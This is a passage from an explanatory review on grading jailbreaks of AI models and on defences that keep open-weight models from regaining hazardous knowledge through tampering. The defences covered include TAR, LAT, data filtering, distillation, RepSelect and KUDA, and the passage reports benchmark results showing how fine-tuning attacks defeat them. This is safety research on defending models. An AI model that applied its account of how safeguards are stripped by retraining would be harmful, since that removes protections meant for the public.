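Capability gain again matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. It scores 3 if the jailbroken model is about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards, and 0 if the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, in which case the developer should handle it through its normal policies. Scope scores 3 if the jailbreak works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. Discovery scores 0 if finding the jailbreak takes a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment, and 3 if anyone can look it up. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

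Scoring jailbreaks against existing tools is sensible because it directs attention to those that make attackers more dangerous. By Anthropic's account, the finding that led to the suspension of Fable 5 would probably have scored zero. But existing tools include other companies' models. If a rival model of similar ability has weak safeguards, a jailbreak of a well-protected model adds little to what attackers can already do, so it scores lower. Two companies with equally poor safeguards could therefore each rate their own jailbreaks as minor, even if the harm to the public was serious.

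Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome Anthropic's rating scale but point out that companies generally grade reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to play down what they find. They want an independent body to receive and rate jailbreaks, as a coordination centre has done for ordinary software flaws since 1988. They also want shared ratings for other catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, which neither cyber framework covers.

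## Defences against recovery, 2024 to 2026

The classifiers around Claude Fable 5 can work because every request passes through Anthropic's computers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the classifiers. They can also retrain the model or edit its activations, and the company can neither see nor reverse the changes. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH* that defences which supervise fine-tuning, or repair a model afterwards, have the same weakness, because they need a company to control the process. Protection for an open model therefore has to lie in its weights or in its training data. Because publication is permanent, that protection also has to withstand future attacks.

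### Simulating the attack during training

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR, an iterative method designed to make safeguards survive fine-tuning.

1. The program copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on forbidden material, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how much forbidden ability the copy has regained.
3. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less.
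4. It trains the original on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities.

If *W* stands for the original weights, the loss is

loss = average over simulated attacks of *F*(attacked *W*) + λ × *R*(*W*)

where *F* is high when the attacked copy has regained the ability, *R* is high when the original does badly on ordinary text, and λ sets the balance.

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to lose the ability to write limericks. Version A writes a good limerick 1% of the time, but this rises to 60% after 50 steps of fine-tuning. Version B starts at 3% and reaches only 10% after the same attack. Version A is better by the objective of ordinary unlearning, but version B is better by TAR's.

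The choice of *F* also matters. Tamirisa and colleagues found that training to make the attacked copy's errors as large as possible mostly raised them at the start of an attack, after which they fell again. For hazardous knowledge, they instead trained to make the copy's predictions as uncertain as possible, which resisted attack for longer.

TAR can only prepare a model for attacks like those it simulates. A real attacker can use other data, take larger steps or continue for longer. Tamirisa and colleagues first reported that TAR resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps. According to Hossain and colleagues, a 2025 review by Casper and others found many claims of resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences withstood only several hundred in tests by outside teams.

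Latent adversarial training (LAT) prepares a model for tampering with less compute, because it disturbs the model's activations instead of retraining a copy. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues applied it to unlearning, among other tasks, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). As when LAT is used against jailbreaks, the disturbances have to stay small. For example, if an activation is (1, 2) and can move by at most 0.5, LAT could move it to (1.3, 2.4).

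Latent adversarial training (LAT) might protect against fine-tuning, which also changes activations, but those changes can exceed the limit used in training. When Che and colleagues attacked an unlearning method that combined RMU and LAT, tampering also recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### TamperBench

These defences are hard to compare from their original papers because each paper used its own attacks and measures. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models under common conditions, including versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with TAR, LAT and three other defences. They ran nine tampering attacks on each model, searching over 40 settings for each attack. They kept the setting that produced the most harmful replies without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. A judge scored replies from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness.

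Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The highest score was 0.88 for the undefended Llama and 0.76 for the TAR version. CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning but did not change the average score under malicious attacks. The other defences, including LAT, generally failed.

Even TAR's improvement may be partly due to a loss of general ability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answering in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The judge's score depends partly on how detailed and convincing a reply is, so a model that has become worse at answering questions in general will tend to score lower.

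The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings from the original papers. TAR reduced the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Default settings may not suit a model the defence wasn't designed for, so the researchers tuned two of the defences against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning helped in some cases. Booster, one of the two defences, reduced the score on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 0.56 to 0.07. But under the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.

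These results show that training against simulated tampering has not yet made refusals durable. The harmful requests test whether a model will comply, so the results don't measure how well any method removes knowledge.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Retraining cannot uncover knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They filtered the data in stages to save compute. A quick search for technical terms flagged documents that might be a problem, and a small classifier then checked only those documents to decide which to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

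The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the post-training defences in the comparison did. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

This is by far the strongest published result against retraining, but the attack still took little computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 300 million tokens would require about 12 quintillion operations, which one modern data-centre chip can do in less than a day. Most attackers would probably find it harder to collect that much specialist text than to pay for the computation, but a well-funded group could train well beyond the tested range.

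O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt, for example because a search tool had supplied it. The models had kept their general ability to read and reason, as their developers wanted. Filtering therefore protects best when the missing knowledge is hard to find.

A developer must also decide what to filter before training begins, and can't apply the method to a finished model. Unrelated abilities survived filtering, but it may still affect related ones, such as knowledge of vaccines, because the vaccine literature shares many technical terms with research on dangerous pathogens.

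### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing model, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues distilled unlearned models so that the students wouldn't acquire knowledge the teachers had only suppressed. An unlearned teacher might still have an organisation's founding date in its weights, but if its outputs don't depend on the date, a student that starts from random weights can't learn the date from those outputs.

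One experiment shows why the starting weights matter. Researchers took a model that had learned an ability and trained it to match the outputs of a model that had never had it. The two then behaved alike, but the retrained model relearned the ability much faster. A randomly initialised student trained on the same outputs relearned it slowly. Models that behave identically in ordinary tests can therefore retain very different amounts of knowledge.

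Starting from random weights is expensive, because the student has to learn everything else again as well. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, put the cost on the order of pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model only partly before distilling it:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × random noise

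The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when α is 0 and from noise alone when α is 1. For example, if a weight in the teacher is 0.8 and α is 0.25, the same weight in the student starts at 0.6 plus a quarter of a random number. More noise should destroy more hidden knowledge, but the student then needs longer training to repair its other abilities, and the released model will be less capable if the developer stops that training early.

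On small artificial tasks in language and arithmetic, the strongest version of UNDO was as hard to retrain as a model built from perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train such a model and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. The comparison with perfect filtering is the most convincing result because the filtered model lacked the ability, but the tasks were far simpler than biology. Even with a saving of 20% to 40% on a full training run, the method would be very expensive for a leading model.

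### RepSelect

Sondej and colleagues looked for a more efficient defence by studying which parts of a model's weights change during unlearning and which change during retraining. They ran hazardous biology text through the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and ranked the directions in its activations by how much the activations varied along them. The directions with the most variation represented general content, such as common English words and the word "virus", while those with less variation tended to represent specialised details.

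The top 50 directions also accounted for 36% of the variation in harmless biology text. In a simulated fine-tuning attack, about a third of the weight changes within the analysed directions fell in those 50. For standard unlearning methods, the share was 33% to 41%. This would explain why those methods damage ordinary knowledge and why retraining soon overwrites the changes they make in these directions.

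RepSelect shrinks the most prominent directions before each unlearning update. It first trains a small temporary adapter on the forget set, to bring out behaviour that the model normally suppresses. It then collects the gradients for the forget set and finds their leading directions by singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into separate directions and gives each a size λᵢ. The part of the update along direction *i* becomes

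new part = old part × λₘᵢₙ/λᵢ

where λₘᵢₙ is the smallest size among the leading directions, of which there are normally 512.

In an example with only two directions, the general one has size 10 and the specialised one has size 2, and an update has components of 5 and 1 along them, respectively. RepSelect multiplies the first component by 2/10, which reduces it to 1, and leaves the second unchanged, so the update acts equally on both directions. After the update, the developer discards the adapter.

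The table shows Llama 3.1's results on WMDP biology questions. The score is the average probability the model gives to each token of the correct answer. The researchers limited every method to the same small change in the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. For attacks that involved training, the score is the highest reached during ten passes through the data.

| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
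|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on other hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Rounding to eight bits | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Rounding to four bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| Fine-tuning adapted to RepSelect | Not reported | Not reported | 2.7% |

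The strongest attack recovered 1.8 of the 14 points that RepSelect had removed, or 13%. The recovered fraction for NPO was 48%, though NPO had removed only 2.3 points. Scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell by at most half a point across the three models in the study.

An attack adapted to RepSelect removed the leading 512 directions from its own updates to work only in the space where RepSelect makes most of its changes. This attack and another that copied RepSelect's shrinking step both did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. In separate tests, putting five related examples in the prompt also failed to bring the knowledge back.

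Sondej and colleagues report that, after relearning, RepSelect's reduction in answer probability was 4 to 40 times the best competing method's. The ratio is large partly because the other methods reduced the probability very little within the limit on disturbance. Even when the researchers allowed 30 times as much disturbance, the probability of the correct answers after the attack was above 11% with every competing method. RepSelect reduced it to 0.5% at that setting, but the model's MMLU score fell by about 22 points.

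The fine-tuning attack used only 282 sentences, three versions of each of 94 facts, while O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens. Sondej and colleagues also tuned each unlearning method to withstand this attack, whereas TamperBench tunes the attack against each model. RepSelect has therefore withstood a good variety of attacks, but it has not yet been shown to withstand a long attack or one by a determined outside team.

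It was also less successful at removing tendencies than knowledge. Fine-tuning raised an unlearned Qwen model's probability of replies that encourage cruelty to animals from 9.0% to 18.3%. The researchers argue that small reductions compound, since a 13% reduction per token leaves a 50-token answer with only 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰). But that calculation covers one exact answer. Someone who wants a cruel reply will accept thousands of wordings, and the chance of getting one of them may have fallen much less.

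The paper also contains a mathematical guarantee, which assumes that the attacker's changes have the same structure as the forget-set gradients and that RepSelect removes the leading *k* directions completely. The share of the attack that overlaps with the unlearned space is then

sum of λᵢ² for *i* above *k* / sum of all λᵢ²

With sizes of 3, 1 and 1 and *k* equal to 1, the share is 2/11, or 18%. This limits how much of the attack reaches the edited space, but not how much knowledge the attack recovers. An attacker also does not have to satisfy the first assumption.

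### KUDA

In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also try to keep unlearning from affecting what a model needs for other subjects. Their method first looks for the layers that store facts by scrambling a question until the model can no longer answer it, then restoring the activations of one component at a time. If restoring a component makes the right answer much more likely, that component probably helps to retrieve the fact. KUDA then changes a few neighbouring layers that score well on this test, but only their feed-forward parts, which process each token separately.

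It then turns the activations for hazardous text away from their original direction, much as circuit breakers do. If cos is the cosine between the old and new activations, the forget loss is

loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(β × (1 − cos))

where σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and a smaller β makes the forgetting stronger. With β at 1, the loss falls from 1.39 when the direction is unchanged to 0.63 when the new activations are at right angles to the old.

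To protect other knowledge, KUDA filters each update through a null space, keeping only the weight changes that don't affect ordinary text. Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and the second input is always zero for ordinary text. Changing the second weight then has no effect on ordinary text, but it changes the result for any hazardous text where the second input isn't zero. Real inputs are rarely exactly zero, so KUDA also allows changes in directions where ordinary text varies only slightly. If this condition is too strict, the model forgets almost nothing.

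On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, KUDA reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 74.2% to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 73.0% to 68.9%. Also changing some of the weights in the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens, reduced MMLU accuracy to 45.8% but lowered biology accuracy by only one more point.

Rounding the weights did not bring back the knowledge that KUDA had removed from Qwen3. Biology accuracy was 27.6% with eight-bit weights and 26.7% with four-bit weights, though four-bit rounding lowered MMLU to 65.1%. Fang and colleagues also tried a published attack that points the model towards the important words in a question. On a benchmark of books and news articles, the attack recovered answers from RMU, but KUDA's accuracy stayed below that of a reference model without the deleted material.

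The unlearned models were not retrained to test whether KUDA survives relearning. It may, but its resistance to rounding is not evidence that it does, because an edit can be large enough to survive rounding and still be easy to reverse with a few training steps.

### What a fair test includes

The most important part of a fair test is a control model that never had the knowledge, like the one *UNO* used for image generators. Chen and colleagues use such a control to test models that handle both images and text. They retrain the unlearned model and the control on the same target data for the same amount of training. If the unlearned model improves much more than the control, it had probably kept some of the knowledge.

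Suppose the unlearned model and the control both answer 25% of the questions correctly before retraining. After 500 steps, the unlearned model reaches 55% and the control reaches 40%. Half of the unlearned model's 30-point gain is ordinary learning, and the other half suggests that knowledge remained. After 5,000 steps, both might reach 65% because both have learned the material. Results should cover the whole course of retraining, since the final scores alone wouldn't show the earlier difference. The questions should also concern facts that the training data doesn't reveal, as in Deeb and Roger's test.

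The control's score is also the target. RepSelect reduced the average probability of answer tokens to 2%, but a model with no knowledge of biology might well score higher, because grammar alone makes some words easy to predict. A score far below the control's may mean the method has trained the model to avoid the answer, which is a form of suppression.

A control also helps show when a high robustness score reflects damage to the model. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, gradient ascent scored highest for robustness, at 0.88, while the control, a model that had never learned the material, scored 0.78. But gradient ascent had reduced the model's score for general usefulness from 0.42 to 0.07. The model looked harder to attack than the control because it could barely answer anything.

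Such a control is easy to make for invented facts like those in TOFU, but Sondej and colleagues avoid benchmarks of this kind because knowledge added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove permanently than knowledge from pretraining. Fang and colleagues consider a control unavailable for real hazardous knowledge because the material is scattered throughout the training data. A researcher could apply an unlearning method to O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, then retrain it alongside their filtered one. The filtered model would be only an approximate control, because some relevant documents will have escaped the filter.

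Chen and colleagues tested 13 measures of whether a model has the target knowledge. They trained some models with that knowledge and others without it, then checked how often each measure ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it. Multiple-choice accuracy ranked them correctly only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. A statistical comparison of the models' answer probabilities with those of a control was correct 99% of the time, though it was less reliable after retraining. The study used one family of invented profiles and one image-and-text model, so the figures may not carry over to WMDP, but they are a reason not to rely on multiple-choice accuracy alone.

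Attackers choose their own settings, so a tester should search over learning rates, training data and training lengths for each model, as TamperBench does. The attacks should include fine-tuning on harmless data, rounding the weights, prompting and changing activations. At least one should come from people who know how the defence works but did not design it. If a defence removes information, the tester should also supply that information in the prompt to measure how much protection the removal gives in practice.

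Tests of general ability can miss damage to a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. MMLU covers dozens of subjects, so a model could lose most of its knowledge of virology and still score almost as well as before. Fang and colleagues made the problem harder by using harmless text close to the hazardous subjects as the retain set. With this retain set and a similar level of forgetting, KUDA scored 54.5% on MMLU and RMU scored 51.9%. It would be better to test models directly on vaccines, infection control and other legitimate uses of the same knowledge.

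No finite set of attacks can prove that an unlearned model has lost the knowledge, however closely it matches the control. A developer can report only how much effort failed to recover it. For open weights, that should be at least as much effort as a serious attacker could put in, and the developer has to decide how much to test before release.
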